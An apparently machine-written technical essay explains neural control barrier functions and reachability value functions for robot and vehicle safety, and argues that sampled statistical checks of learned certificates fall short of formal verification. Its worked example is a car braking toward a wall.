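# Neural barrier and reachability certificates checked by sampling instead of proof

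## Barrier functions, reachability value functions and the claim they make

A safety certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state of a controlled system, such as a car, a drone or a robot arm, and whose properties guarantee that a suitable controller can keep the system out of danger. The two main kinds in the literature are control barrier functions, which developed alongside stability theory, and reachability value functions, which come from the theory of differential games. Engineers used to derive these functions by hand or compute them numerically for small systems. Researchers in robotics and safe reinforcement learning (training a controller by trial and error under safety constraints) now train neural networks for the same purpose. A trained network is only a candidate until someone proves that it is a certificate. Researchers usually test it on a finite sample of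 states, but the guarantee depends on all of them.

### Staying inside a set

In the standard model, the state x is a list of numbers, such as position, speed and heading, that determines how the system can move next. At each instant the controller picks a control u from a set U, which is bounded because motors and brakes have limits. The state then changes at the rate dx/dt = f(x, u). Some states are unsafe, and the aim is never to enter them.

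A car driving straight at a wall illustrates the problem with two state variables, the distance d to the wall in metres and the speed v in metres per second. The distance shrinks at the rate v. The control is the acceleration, and the brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s². A state is unsafe if d is below zero.

A controller must avoid both the unsafe states and the states from which it can no longer avoid them. A car 10 m from the wall and approaching at 20 m/s will hit it, because the car needs 40 m to stop. The controller therefore needs an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system, once inside, never leaves under a suitable control. If such a set contains no unsafe state, a system that starts in it can stay safe indefinitely. Full braking from speed v takes v²/10 metres, so the states whose distance d to the wall satisfies d ≥ v²/10 form an invariant set. The function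 h(d, v) = d − v²/10 is non-negative on exactly those states. Its zero level set, where h = 0, is the boundary, from which full braking stops the car just as its bumper touches the wall.

### The barrier condition

The goal is to tell from h alone, without simulating any drive, that the set is invariant. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) credits the basic criterion to the mathematician Nagumo, who found it in the 1940s. For a smooth h whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, the system stays in the set where h ≥ 0 exactly when h is not decreasing at any boundary point. This criterion applies to systems without a control input, and a controller relying on it would have no warning before the boundary. Some later definitions therefore required a control that keeps h from decreasing anywhere in the set, which is much stricter than safety needs. For the car,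 it would require full braking at every speed, however far away the wall is.

The modern definition relaxes the demand in the interior. A continuously differentiable function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if, for every state x of the region in question,

max over u in U of ∇h(x)·f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The left side is the rate of change of h under the best allowed control. Deep inside the set h is large, so the inequality lets it fall quickly; at the boundary the right side is zero and Nagumo's criterion returns. A common choice is α(h) = γh with a positive constant γ, which forbids h to decay faster than an exponential with rate γ. Ames and colleagues state the resulting theorem: any controller that always satisfies the inequality, and whose output varies with the state at a bounded rate, keeps the system in the set. For closed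 and bounded sets they also give a converse, so the condition asks for no more than safety requires.

For the car, dh/dt = −v − (v/5)u. Full braking, u = −5, makes this zero at every speed, and −α(h) is never positive where h ≥ 0. This line of algebra proves the inequality for all of the infinitely many states in the set. The inequality fails outside the set, because full braking still gives zero while the right side is now positive. A car that is already too close to stop in time cannot recover the missing distance. Definitions differ on whether the inequality must also hold outside the set. Ames and colleagues require it on a larger region, so that the controller drives the system back to the set after a disturbance. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) requires it only where h ≥ 0, and the car's h is a certificate under that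 definition.

The second requirement is that the set where h ≥ 0 contain no unsafe state. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) combines both requirements in one formula: for every safe state, either h is negative or the inequality holds, and for every unsafe state, h is negative. Plain distance, h = d, meets the second requirement but fails the first. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the control, so no action can satisfy the inequality close to the wall.

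Researchers have extended the theory to other kinds of system, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes. In discrete time, every state with h ≥ 0 must have an allowed control that makes the next value of h at least (1 − γ) times the current one, with γ between 0 and 1. In a stochastic system, the inequality constrains the expected next value of h, and the guarantee weakens to an upper bound on the probability of leaving the set within a given time.

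### The reachability value function

For the car, school physics gives a formula for h. No such formula is known for most systems, and Choi and colleagues name the lack of a general method for constructing CBFs as their main drawback. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability provides a method, but it requires a lot of computation.

Reachability analysis starts from a safety margin l(x), which is non-negative on safe states and negative on unsafe ones; for the car, l is d. The value function V(x, t) is the lowest margin between time t and a final time T, starting from x, when the controller keeps that minimum as high as possible. If a disturbance w such as wind also acts, V is calculated for the worst disturbance. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that the disturbance may respond to the controller's choice at each instant, so the guarantee holds in the worst case.

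The backward reachable tube consists of the states where V is negative at the start, from which no control can prevent failure within the horizon. Bansal and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, where the states to avoid include those from which the aircraft will come too close despite the best possible manoeuvre. A tube counts failure at any time up to T, whereas a backward reachable set, in their usage, counts only failure at T.

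The value function solves an equation known as the Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality. For every state x and every time t,

min { l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over w of ∇V·f(x, u, w) } = 0,

with V(x, T) = l(x) at the end. Since the smaller of the two terms is zero, neither can be negative. The first says that the worst future margin cannot exceed the present one. When it is zero, the worst moment is now. When it is positive, the worst moment lies ahead, the second term must vanish, and V stays constant along the trajectory that both sides play optimally. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) treats the left side as a quantity in its own right, the residual, which is zero everywhere for the true V. For a learned V it generally is not. (The true V may have kinks where it has no gradient, and mathematicians give the equation a weaker meaning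 at those points.)

With an unlimited horizon, the car's best strategy is full braking and its closest approach to the wall is d − v²/10, so the value function is again h. This satisfies the equation because l − V equals v²/10 and the other term is zero, so the smaller of the two is zero. A short horizon gives a smaller tube. At 19.5 m/s a braking car covers 17 m in the first second, so the one-second tube contains only distances below 17 m at that speed, although the car needs 38.025 m to stop.

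The two functions agree here because, as Choi and colleagues show, the infinite-horizon value function satisfies the CBF inequality wherever it has a gradient. They also show that its safe set is the largest possible. A hand-built CBF often excludes part of that set. Ames and colleagues describe an intermediate approach, which fixes an evasive manoeuvre in advance, such as rapid deceleration, and defines h(x) as the lowest margin along it. Under mild conditions this h is a CBF, but the choice of manoeuvre limits its safe set.

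### From certificate to safety filter

Engineers use either function in a safety filter, a component that overrides a controller when the certificate classifies the next action as unsafe. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a filter needs a fallback policy that can keep the system in the safe set, a monitor that checks each proposed action, and a rule for intervening. The certificate supplies the monitor and the information needed to compute the fallback.

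A filter based on a value function usually works as a switch. It leaves the main controller alone while V is clearly positive and applies the control that maximises ∇V·f when V is near zero. In the car example, the filter does nothing until the last possible moment, then brakes fully. This interferes as little as possible, but Choi and colleagues warn that it can be jerky and sensitive to errors in the gradient.

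A CBF filter acts earlier and more gently than the switching filter. At each instant it solves a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program, to find the control closest to the proposed one among the allowed controls that satisfy the CBF inequality. Suppose the car is 30 m from the wall at 15 m/s, so that h = 7.5, and take α(h) = h. The inequality then requires braking at 2.5 m/s² or more, while the switching filter would not yet intervene. Ames and colleagues first write this program without limits on u. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) confines u to the bounded set U, and the program can then have no solution if h is not a CBF.

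Filters matter more as the controllers behind them become harder to inspect. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) proposes them as a deterministic layer beneath learned driving and robot policies whose worst-case behaviour nobody can certify by inspection. The argument is persuasive, but it makes safety depend entirely on the certificate, because the filter uses the certificate's value to determine when to step in and its gradient to determine what to do.

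### A candidate that is wrong in one place

Suppose that someone has trained a network on the car problem and obtained

d − v²/10 + 2 max(0, v − 19).

The first two terms are the true certificate. The last is a single ReLU unit, the function max(0, z) that many neural networks use as a building block, so a real network could easily contain such a flaw. The candidate is exactly right up to 19 m/s. At 19.5 m/s it accepts a distance of 37.025 m as safe, although stopping takes 38.025 m. A switching filter that uses the candidate lets the car continue until it is 37.025 m from the wall and then brakes as hard as it can, but the car still hits the wall at about 3.2 m/s. At the same state, a quadratic-program filter requires braking at 10.3 m/s², about twice what the brakes can deliver, so its program has no solution.

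This is a false safe state, meaning that the learned function classifies it as safe although failure from it is unavoidable. In this example, such states fill a sliver that widens from zero at 19 m/s to 2 m at 20 m/s. They take up 0.1% of the area of the box with d from 0 to 50 and v from 0 to 20.

A counterexample, a state where a certificate condition fails, is not necessarily a false safe state. Above 19 m/s, the candidate's value falls at 10 m/s even under the best allowed control, so with α(h) = h the inequality fails wherever that value is between 0 and 10. This region is about 1% of the box, and the car can still stop from most of it. A steeper α shrinks the region, but no α removes it, because the right side of the inequality is always zero at the boundary. The size of the failure region a test has to find therefore depends on whether it checks the inequality or simulates drives.

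### Why networks replaced grids and polynomials

The older methods would solve the car problem immediately. The standard way to compute a value function is to lay a grid over the state space and work backward in time from the final condition, updating V at every grid point. With N points per axis and n state variables, the grid has Nⁿ points. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the usual limit for this method at five or six state variables.

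Faster hardware has not changed that scaling. Weekly and Bayen wrote a solver for graphics processors that handles a four-dimensional pursuit problem with 31 points per axis in 16 milliseconds. With 51 points per axis, about 6.8 million cells, it takes 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times the interval between updates for a controller running at 30 updates a second. They describe four dimensions as the ceiling for such real-time use and write that they "only move the constants" in the exponential growth. An example in Lin and Bansal (2023), *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, has three cars that must avoid one another, which already requires nine state variables. A grid with 51 points per axis would need some 2.3 × 10¹⁵ values, or about nine petabytes in single precision for one moment in time. Bansal and colleagues report that researchers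 computed tubes for a ten-dimensional model of a hovering quadrotor by splitting it into smaller subsystems, but most systems do not split so neatly.

Sum-of-squares programming can prove the certificate conditions without a grid. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials cannot be negative anywhere, so if the conditions can be written in that form, the claim that they hold for every state becomes a finite problem that standard optimisation software can handle. In the version that Ames and colleagues give, however, the dynamics, safety margin, controller and barrier function must all be polynomials. A turning car's motion involves the sine and cosine of its heading, so an engineer must first approximate or rewrite the model. Vertovec and colleagues add that the user has to choose the polynomial terms carefully. Polynomials also limit which safe sets one can express, according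 to *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025).

Neural networks have neither restriction. They can represent complicated boundaries, place few demands on the dynamics, and can be trained to meet the certificate conditions at sampled states without storing a grid. Lin and Bansal say that for DeepReach, a widely used tool that learns value functions this way, the computing resources needed for training grow with the complexity of the value function rather than the resolution of a grid, but that the resulting tube is only as accurate as the learned function. Grid solutions also contain numerical errors, and Weekly and Bayen advise treating a thin band along the boundary as uncertain, but in theory the error vanishes as the grid gets finer. Sum-of-squares methods come with a proof, while a trained network has neither a proof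 nor a comparable convergence guarantee.

### Sampled checks and verification

The CBF inequality, the exclusion of unsafe states and the variational inequality are all stated "for every state", and the safety theorems don't hold without that condition. A set is not invariant if the system can leave through even a small part of its boundary, and a controller pursuing some other goal may repeatedly steer the system there.

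A sampled check tests the conditions at finitely many randomly drawn states, or simulates runs from them. One counterexample is enough to refute a candidate, but passing the check does not by itself establish that the candidate is valid, because the check does not test the states between the samples. A hundred random draws from the car's box would miss all of the flawed candidate's false safe states about nine times in ten. Bansal and colleagues likewise call most simulation insufficient for verification, because verification must account for all possible behaviours.

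Verification is a proof that the conditions hold at every state of the region. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) separated training from verification. For a steering problem with two state variables, they generated training points on a 256 by 256 mesh and trained a controller and a barrier network together until the training error on those points reached zero. The barrier network had a single hidden layer of ten neurons. They then used an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any real numbers satisfy a logical combination of equations and inequalities, to check the conditions over the whole region.

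Even a proof holds only for the stated model. If a wet road cuts the car's braking to 4 m/s², stopping from 19.5 m/s takes 47.5 m, and the true certificate d − v²/10 accepts states from which the car will crash. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, lists other requirements for a working filter, including up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

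## How the functions are learned from sampled states

To train a certificate, researchers turn its conditions into a loss, a number that measures how badly a network violates them at a batch of sampled states. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. Neural CBF methods penalise violations of the barrier conditions directly. Safe reinforcement learning estimates the reachability value function from recorded experience, and DeepReach trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. These methods sample different states, so their errors tend to occur in different regions of the state space.

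### Penalties on the barrier conditions

The usual loss for a neural CBF adds up three averages:

mean over safe samples of max(0, ε − h(x))
+ mean over unsafe samples of max(0, ε + h(x))
+ mean over all samples of max(0, ε − α(h(x)) − max over u in U of ∇h(x)·f(x, u)).

Each term is a hinge penalty, which is zero where its condition holds by at least a small margin ε and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The term for unsafe samples pushes h below zero on those states, and the last line enforces the CBF inequality. Without the safe samples, a network could output −1 everywhere and satisfy the other conditions with an empty safe set, if the CBF inequality applies only where h ≥ 0.

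Standard software differentiates the network to obtain ∇h. The best u is easy to find for the car because acceleration enters the dynamics linearly, so the best choice is always one of its limits. For harder systems, researchers can train a controller network alongside h, as Zhao and colleagues did, and use its output in place of the maximum.

Engineers label as safe only the states they are confident about, such as a slow car far from the wall, and let the derivative penalty determine which of the remaining states count as safe. If they labelled every state outside the wall as safe, that would include a car 10 m away at 20 m/s, and no function that is non-negative there can satisfy the other conditions everywhere.

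Even in this simple problem, a low loss is weak evidence that a candidate is valid. With ε = 0, α(h) = h and the derivative penalty applied only where h ≥ 0, the flawed candidate d − v²/10 + 2 max(0, v − 19) has zero penalty on safe and unsafe samples. Its derivative penalty averages 0.05 over the box of states, although the worst violation is 10. Moving the kink from 19 to 19.9 m/s would lower the average to 0.005 and leave the worst violation at 10.

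Training can also fail more visibly. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, trained a neural CBF as a baseline for a small racing car with seven state variables. After 20 hours of training, the CBF's safe set overlapped heavily with the states where the car is off the track.

### The discounted safety Bellman update

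Reinforcement learning needs no formula for the dynamics. It uses recorded transitions, each consisting of a state x, a control u and the state x′ one time step later. In discrete time the value function satisfies

V(x) = min { l(x), max over u of V(x′) },

because the worst margin from now on is either the present one or the worst one from the next state onward. The standard recipe is to start from a guess and repeatedly replace V by the right-hand side. However, this equation also has false solutions. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, point out that any sufficiently low constant solves it. A function that equals −1,000 everywhere, and so declares every state unsafe, is one example.

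Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, removed the false solutions by adding a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the γ in the barrier condition). In the version with a neural network, Q(x, u) estimates the worst margin if the controller first applies u and then acts as safely as it can. Training moves Q towards a target y:

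y = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min { l(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) },
loss = mean over recorded transitions of (Q(x, u) − y)².

One can read 1 − γ as the probability that the episode ends now, in which case only the present margin counts. The discount makes the update a contraction, meaning that if two value functions differ by at most D before the update, they differ by at most γD after it. Repeated exact updates therefore converge to the same solution from any starting point.

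The discounted value function is at least as high as the true one everywhere, because discounting gives extra weight to the present margin l(x), which is never smaller than min { l(x), max V(x′) }. The discounted safe set therefore contains the true safe set but, in general, also wrongly includes some states from which failure is unavoidable.

For the car, one can calculate the error that would remain even if training were perfect. The distance to the wall only shrinks, so the discounted value is a weighted average of the present and future distances, with weight (1 − γ)γᵏ on the distance k steps ahead. The calculation lets the distance go below zero after a crash. With ten steps per second and γ = 0.99, the discounted value at 20 m/s is already positive just beyond 34.96 m, about 5 m less than the 40 m the car needs to stop. A car that starts braking there hits the wall at about 7 m/s. The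 error falls to 55 cm with γ = 0.999 and to less than 6 cm with γ = 0.9999.

Akametalu and colleagues prove that a closely related discounted formulation has the same bias, so the computed unsafe set lies inside the true one. They correct for this by raising the threshold for "safe" from zero to a positive level that depends on the discount rate and the longest possible time until the worst moment. The correction therefore requires a bound on that time. In practice, researchers usually choose γ very close to 1 or raise it during training. At γ = 0.9999, though, the contraction property guarantees that each update reduces the error by only 0.01%.

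The direction of the bias from discounting depends on the task. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) covers systems that must reach a target while avoiding failure. An episode that ends before the system reaches the target counts as a failure, so discounting makes the result pessimistic. Hsu and colleagues prove that the set computed with discounting lies inside the true set for every discount factor γ. In a pure safety problem, discounting makes the result optimistic, because an episode that ends before the crash counts as a success.

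Another option is to give up the signed margin. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, argue that discounted worst-margin methods do not represent the true safe set accurately. They instead add up a running cost that is zero outside the failure set and negative inside it. Discounting multiplies each contribution by a positive weight, so it cannot change the sign of the total, and the exact solution is negative at all the states from which failure is unavoidable and no others. That solution is zero on the whole safe set, but a trained network is never exactly zero, so someone has to choose a tolerance, and a distant crash may fall within it. At γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a crash 40 seconds ahead has less than 2% of the weight of an immediate one.

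### States that the policy does not visit

Hsu and colleagues prove that their learning rule converges for a finite grid of states and controls if the learner keeps trying every control in every state indefinitely. They note that deep networks lack this guarantee. A network has to generalise from the states in its data, and in reinforcement learning the current policy generates most of that data.

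As the policy improves, it stays further from danger, and new data from the edge of the safe set become rare. For example, a car that has learned to brake early no longer produces transitions at 19.5 m/s and 38 m from the wall. The network's values near the edge then depend on old data or on extrapolation from other states. A switching filter intervenes only near the boundary, so a system that uses one does reach those states.

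Hsu and colleagues observed this kind of error in a simulated game between two cars, with six state variables in total. The attacker tries to reach a target before the defender catches it. When the defender made an unusual turn, the cars entered a joint state that had rarely come up in training, and the network's value for that state was inaccurate.

Starting episodes from random states and adding random actions both help. But policy data have an advantage in large problems. If the state includes a hundred lidar distances, most randomly drawn combinations don't correspond to any physical scene, and a network trained on them would use most of its capacity on situations that cannot occur.

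The maximum over u′ in the target introduces another error. It favors controls whose values the network overestimates, which tends to make the learned values too optimistic. Hsu and colleagues use a double deep Q-network, in which one network selects the control and another evaluates it. This standard method reduces the bias but does not remove it.

### Learning the policy and the safe set together

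The update above maximises only safety, but most applications also have a task. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) surveys methods that combine the two. The older approach, the constrained Markov decision process, maximises reward while keeping the expected sum of future safety costs below a threshold. It permits some violations by design, and someone has to tune the threshold for each environment.

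Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces the sum with the worst future violation. Let c(x) be the size of the violation at state x, which is zero if x is safe, and let C(x) be the worst violation that the current policy will encounter from x. The learner estimates C with the update

C(x) ← (1 − γ) c(x) + γ max { c(x), C(x′) }.

A state is feasible if some policy can avoid all violations from it. The policy is then trained to reduce a loss that treats the two kinds of starting state differently:

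−R(x) + λ(x) C(x) if x is feasible, and C(x) if it is not,

where R(x) is the expected discounted reward. The weight λ(x) is a Lagrange multiplier, which training increases at states where violations persist. From a feasible state the policy thus pursues reward subject to safety, and from an infeasible one it only tries to limit the damage.

In this update, x′ is the state that the current policy reaches, whereas the value function in the Hamilton-Jacobi equation assumes the best possible control. C therefore describes what this policy will do, and a poor policy has a small feasible set. Ganai and colleagues say the main challenge is finding the largest feasible set. C also shapes the policy, which in turn determines which states supply the data for C.

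### DeepReach

Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced DeepReach in 2021. It requires a model of the dynamics but no simulated runs. The training program draws random states and times, typically about 65,000 per step, and computes the residual of the Hamilton-Jacobi variational inequality at each. The loss is the average size of the residual:

loss = mean of | min { l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of ∇V·f(x, u) } |.

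The network uses sine activations, where many others use ReLU. The residual contains the network's derivatives, which are smooth with sine activations but jump between linear pieces with ReLU.

The equation determines V only in combination with the final condition V(x, T) = l(x). The original DeepReach had a separate loss term for this condition. A variant from 2024 builds it into the network's output, as Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, explain. With τ = T − t for the time remaining and N for the raw network output,

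V(x, t) = l(x) + τ N(x, t).

Givens and colleagues write g for the margin l. The second term vanishes at τ = 0, so the final condition holds exactly for any weights. The construction does not guarantee that V is correct at earlier times. For example, if N is positive at some state, V exceeds the present margin there, which the true value function never does.

Training follows a curriculum that starts with times close to T and gradually extends to earlier ones, because the value at any time depends on later values. This ordering is essential for hard problems. When Feng and colleagues removed it, the share of the state space that their method could certify statistically fell from 94% to zero for a quadrotor with 13 state variables, and from 76% to zero for the racing car.

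### Labels from simulated control

The residual compares the network only with its own derivatives and the model. Feng and colleagues found that DeepReach can learn a badly wrong function while its training loss is low, even for a drone that moves only up and down. To address this, they give the network approximate values of V at some states. They compute these values with model predictive control (MPC), which simulates possible control sequences and picks the best.

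To label a state, the program adds random noise to a reference control sequence to produce 100 variants, then simulates each one. The variant whose lowest margin is highest becomes the new reference, and the program repeats the process ten times. The label is the lowest margin of the final reference. States along its trajectory get labels too, so 300 starting states yielded about 10,000 labelled points for the drone.

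Each of these labels is the outcome of an actual control sequence, and the best controller does at least as well. A label therefore cannot exceed the true value, apart from errors due to the simulator's 0.02-second steps. A poor search makes the label too low, which is the safe direction for an error.

The network first trains on the labels alone. It then goes through the curriculum with a loss that adds a weighted average of the differences between V and the labels to the residual loss. The program adjusts the weight so that both parts have similar influence on the gradient. Long simulations give noisy labels, so every 0.2 seconds of horizon the program generates new ones by simulating a short stretch and using the learned V to estimate the rest. This improved accuracy in the drone experiment, but it loses the useful property, because if V is too high at the end of the simulated stretch,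 the label can be too high as well.

A final phase targets false safe states, where the label is negative but V is not. The program multiplies the error at these states by 100V. But when V is below 0.01, this factor is less than one, so the false safe states closest to the boundary receive a smaller penalty than ordinary errors.

The combination worked better than either part alone. For the drone, the mean squared error was 7.81 with only the residual, 0.41 with only labels, despite using about 10 million of them, and 0.009 with both. On a 40-dimensional test system whose exact solution can be found by splitting it into parts, the labels reduced the error from 11.27 to 0.0062.

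Feng and colleagues do not treat disturbances. A 2025 extension called MADR adds them, choosing the disturbance in each simulation from the gradient of the current V. If the chosen disturbances are weaker than the worst case, the labels make a state look safer than it is. Givens and colleagues found that MADR misclassified more unsafe states as safe than plain DeepReach did on both of their two-aircraft problems.

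### Why a small average loss is not enough

The average error can be small even when a few errors are large, but safety requires errors to be small everywhere. Lin and Bansal say outlier errors are inevitable in a learning-based approach. Drawing many training samples does little to rule out large errors in high dimensions. In the quadrotor experiment, the curriculum phase drew about 6.5 billion points, but a regular grid of that size over the 13 state variables and time would have only five points per axis.

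A nonzero residual in a small region can also make the candidate wrong far outside it. If the car's speed range is extended to 40 m/s, a candidate could be exact up to 19 m/s, rise to 2 m above the true value between 19 and 20 m/s, and stay 2 m too high at all higher speeds. For an unlimited horizon, its residual would be −10 between 19 and 20 m/s and zero everywhere else. At 30 m/s, the candidate would classify a car as safe even if it were up to 2 m too close to stop. The residual there is still zero because the equation only relates neighbouring values, and above 20 m/s these are all wrong by the same amount. To detect the error, a residual check has to sample speeds between 19 and 20 m/s, which the car passes through later as it brakes.

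In this example the average residual is 0.25, which someone might notice. Suppose the model also has three quantities that stay constant during a drive, such as the car's load, and the flaw occurs only when all three fall within a particular tenth of their ranges. The average then drops to 0.00025, but the worst residual is still −10.

Errors matter most near the zero level set, which is also where the filter acts. An error of 1 m doesn't change whether a state with a true value of 30 m is classified as safe, but it can make an unsafe state at −0.5 m look safe. States within 1 m of the boundary make up only about 4% of the car's original box, so almost all the points in a uniform sample fall where an error of that size would be harmless.

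The standard DeepReach loss also penalizes positive and negative residuals equally, because it takes their absolute value. A negative residual pushes the learned value above the true one and creates false safe states, while a positive residual pushes it below and creates false alarms. A false safe state may cause a crash, whereas a false alarm causes an unnecessary intervention. Givens and colleagues conclude that false safe states can be as frequent as false alarms, and propose a one-sided loss instead. In their tests, DeepReach's value was too high at about a third of states in a three-variable problem and about half in a six-variable one.

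### What the authors tested and what they called a guarantee

According to Ganai and colleagues, Fisac and colleagues tried their update on tasks with up to 18 state variables, including a simulated running robot. Yu and colleagues used up to 112, counting lidar readings. Grid methods cannot handle nearly that many variables, so there was no exact solution to compare with at those sizes. The discounted update has a unique solution, and Yu and colleagues use stochastic approximation theory to support the convergence of their policy, value estimates and multipliers during training. Neither result bounds the error of a particular network after a finite training run. In their survey, Ganai and colleagues list as an open challenge how to check that solutions learned this way are valid.

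Hsu and colleagues tested more thoroughly than most, comparing the network's predictions with simulated runs of the learned policy. They reported the false-success rate, which is how often the network predicted success and the policy then failed. It was 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a steered car with three state variables, and 20% for a lunar lander with six. For the game between two cars, they simulated runs from 11.4 million starting states, and the rate was 23.3%.

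They also checked whether the simulated runs were a fair test. In the game, the learned defender might play badly, which would make the attacker look more successful than it is. They therefore took starts from which the attacker had won and tried all 59,049 combinations of ten successive defender moves. For 33% of these starts, at least one combination stopped the attacker. Simulation against a learned opponent can thus miss a large share of failures.

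The "zero-violation guarantees" in the same paper's abstract come from an additional supervisor, which simulates the learned policy before each action and allows the action only if the simulated run succeeds. This makes the false-success rate zero by construction, as long as an accurate simulator is available while the system operates. The guarantee therefore depends on the simulator, because the learned value function only supplies the policy that the supervisor tests.

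Feng and colleagues use a sampling method from Lin and Bansal to shrink the learned safe set until it passes a statistical test. They call the result a "verified safe set" and the method formal verification. They claim that, with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁶, at most one in a thousand states in the set is unsafe. This is a sampled check, since the set may still contain unsafe states and the test does not locate them. They also ran the racing car 30 times for 25 seconds each from states inside the set. It crashed every time under its original controller and never with the safety filter.

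Givens and colleagues sampled the residual at 200,000 points and derived a bound that holds, with 99.9% confidence, on 99% of the sampling distribution. Their theorem requires the bound to hold everywhere, so they call the resulting safe set an estimate "rather than a formal certificate".

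## What a check on random samples proves

If a check samples states independently from a known distribution, the number of failures gives an upper limit on the share of states that fail the condition. The check cannot prove that the condition holds at every state. The statistical guarantees in the literature on learned certificates all rest on limits of this kind, which go by several names.

### The binomial bound

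Suppose that a fraction p of a region fails some test. The test may be the CBF inequality at a state or a simulated run that starts there. Draw N states independently and count the failures. The probability of counting k or fewer is

sum over i from 0 to k of C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N draws. The sum falls as p grows, because a larger failing region makes a low count less likely. Now choose a small number β and find the ε for which the sum, with ε in place of p, equals β. If p were larger than ε, a count as low as k would have had a probability below β. So with confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the region fails. Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson bound. Here β is the risk that an unlucky sample makes the bound false. It is not the probability of a crash.

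If no sample fails, only the term (1 − ε)ᴺ remains, and ε is roughly ln(1/β)/N. Raising confidence by lowering β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁶ therefore takes only 2.7 times as many samples, while cutting ε tenfold takes ten times as many.

In the braking example, the flawed candidate wrongly marks 0.1% of the box of distances and speeds as safe. A thousand uniform draws miss this region entirely with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. The tester would then report, at β = 10⁻⁶, that at most 1.4% of the box fails. That report would be correct, but a car starting in the missed region would still hit the wall. A single failure among the thousand draws would refute the candidate as a certificate, but it would only raise the bound from 1.4% to 1.7%.

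The choice of test and sampling region can matter more than the number of draws. The candidate rejects about a quarter of the box, and those states cannot be false safe states. Drawing only from the states it accepts lowers the probability of a miss to 26%. Drawing only from states with a learned value between 0 and 2 m lowers it to about 10⁻¹¹, because the flaw fills 2.5% of that band, but choosing the band requires knowing in advance that the candidate is never more than 2 m too high. Testing the CBF inequality also works well here. With α(h) = h, the inequality fails on 1% of the box, and a thousand draws all miss that region less than once in 20,000 attempts.

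### What a small share means in high dimension

The bound does not depend on the number of state variables, so a million clean runs give the same ε for a car with two variables as for a quadrotor with thirteen. This is the main attraction of sampling, but the same ε allows much wider flaws when there are more variables.

If a certificate fails throughout a cube whose sides are a tenth of each variable's range, the cube fills 10⁻³ of the space in three dimensions and 10⁻⁹ in nine. Of 3.7 million uniform samples, about 3,700 would be expected to land in the three-dimensional cube. In nine dimensions, the probability of even one hit is 0.4%, and a 50% chance would take about 690 million samples. If all 3.7 million samples pass, they bound the failing fraction of the space at ε = 10⁻⁵, with confidence 1 − β for β = 10⁻¹⁶. In nine dimensions, that bound still allows a failing cube with sides 28%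 of each range. In 13 dimensions, ε = 10⁻³ allows one with sides 59% of each range.

A cube is a bad case, however. An error that depends on only two of nine variables is as easy to hit as it would be in two dimensions, and a layer of constant thickness along the zero level set doesn't shrink exponentially with dimension. Sampling is weakest against errors that occur only when many variables take particular values together, which are also the errors a designer is least likely to think of.

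### Raising the level that counts as safe

A learned value function usually classifies some states as safe even though its controller fails from them. The simplest fix is to raise the value a state needs to count as safe. Let δ be the highest learned value of any state from which the controller fails. Every state with a learned value above δ is then safe by definition. Nobody can compute δ exactly, so Lin and Bansal estimate it from simulated runs.

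An earlier version of the method kept shrinking the accepted set until a sample from it contained no failures, so one outlier with a high learned value could remove a large part of the set. In the car example, the flawed candidate is up to 2 m too high, but only between 19 and 20 m/s. Raising the level by 2 m removes the flaw, but it also removes 2 m of distance at every lower speed. The truly safe area lost is 39 times the area of the flaw.

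The newer method tolerates failures and counts them. The procedure is:

1. Fix a level δ and draw N states independently from the set where the learned value exceeds δ.
2. Simulate the learned controller from each state and count the k runs that fail.
3. Insert N, k and β into the binomial sum and solve for ε.

The result also bounds the share of states wrongly labeled safe, because the best possible controller does at least as well as the learned one. The theorem applies to a set fixed before sampling. Trying a thousand levels and keeping the largest set that passes multiplies the risk β by up to a thousand, which is still negligible if β is 10⁻¹⁶.

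Lin and Bansal's main example has three cars that move at constant speed and can only steer, with nine state variables in total. They trained the value function with DeepReach. In one accepted set, 731 of 3,684,118 simulated runs ended in a collision, a rate of 0.020%. The upper bound on the true collision rate is 0.021% at 90% confidence and about 0.026% at β = 10⁻¹⁶.

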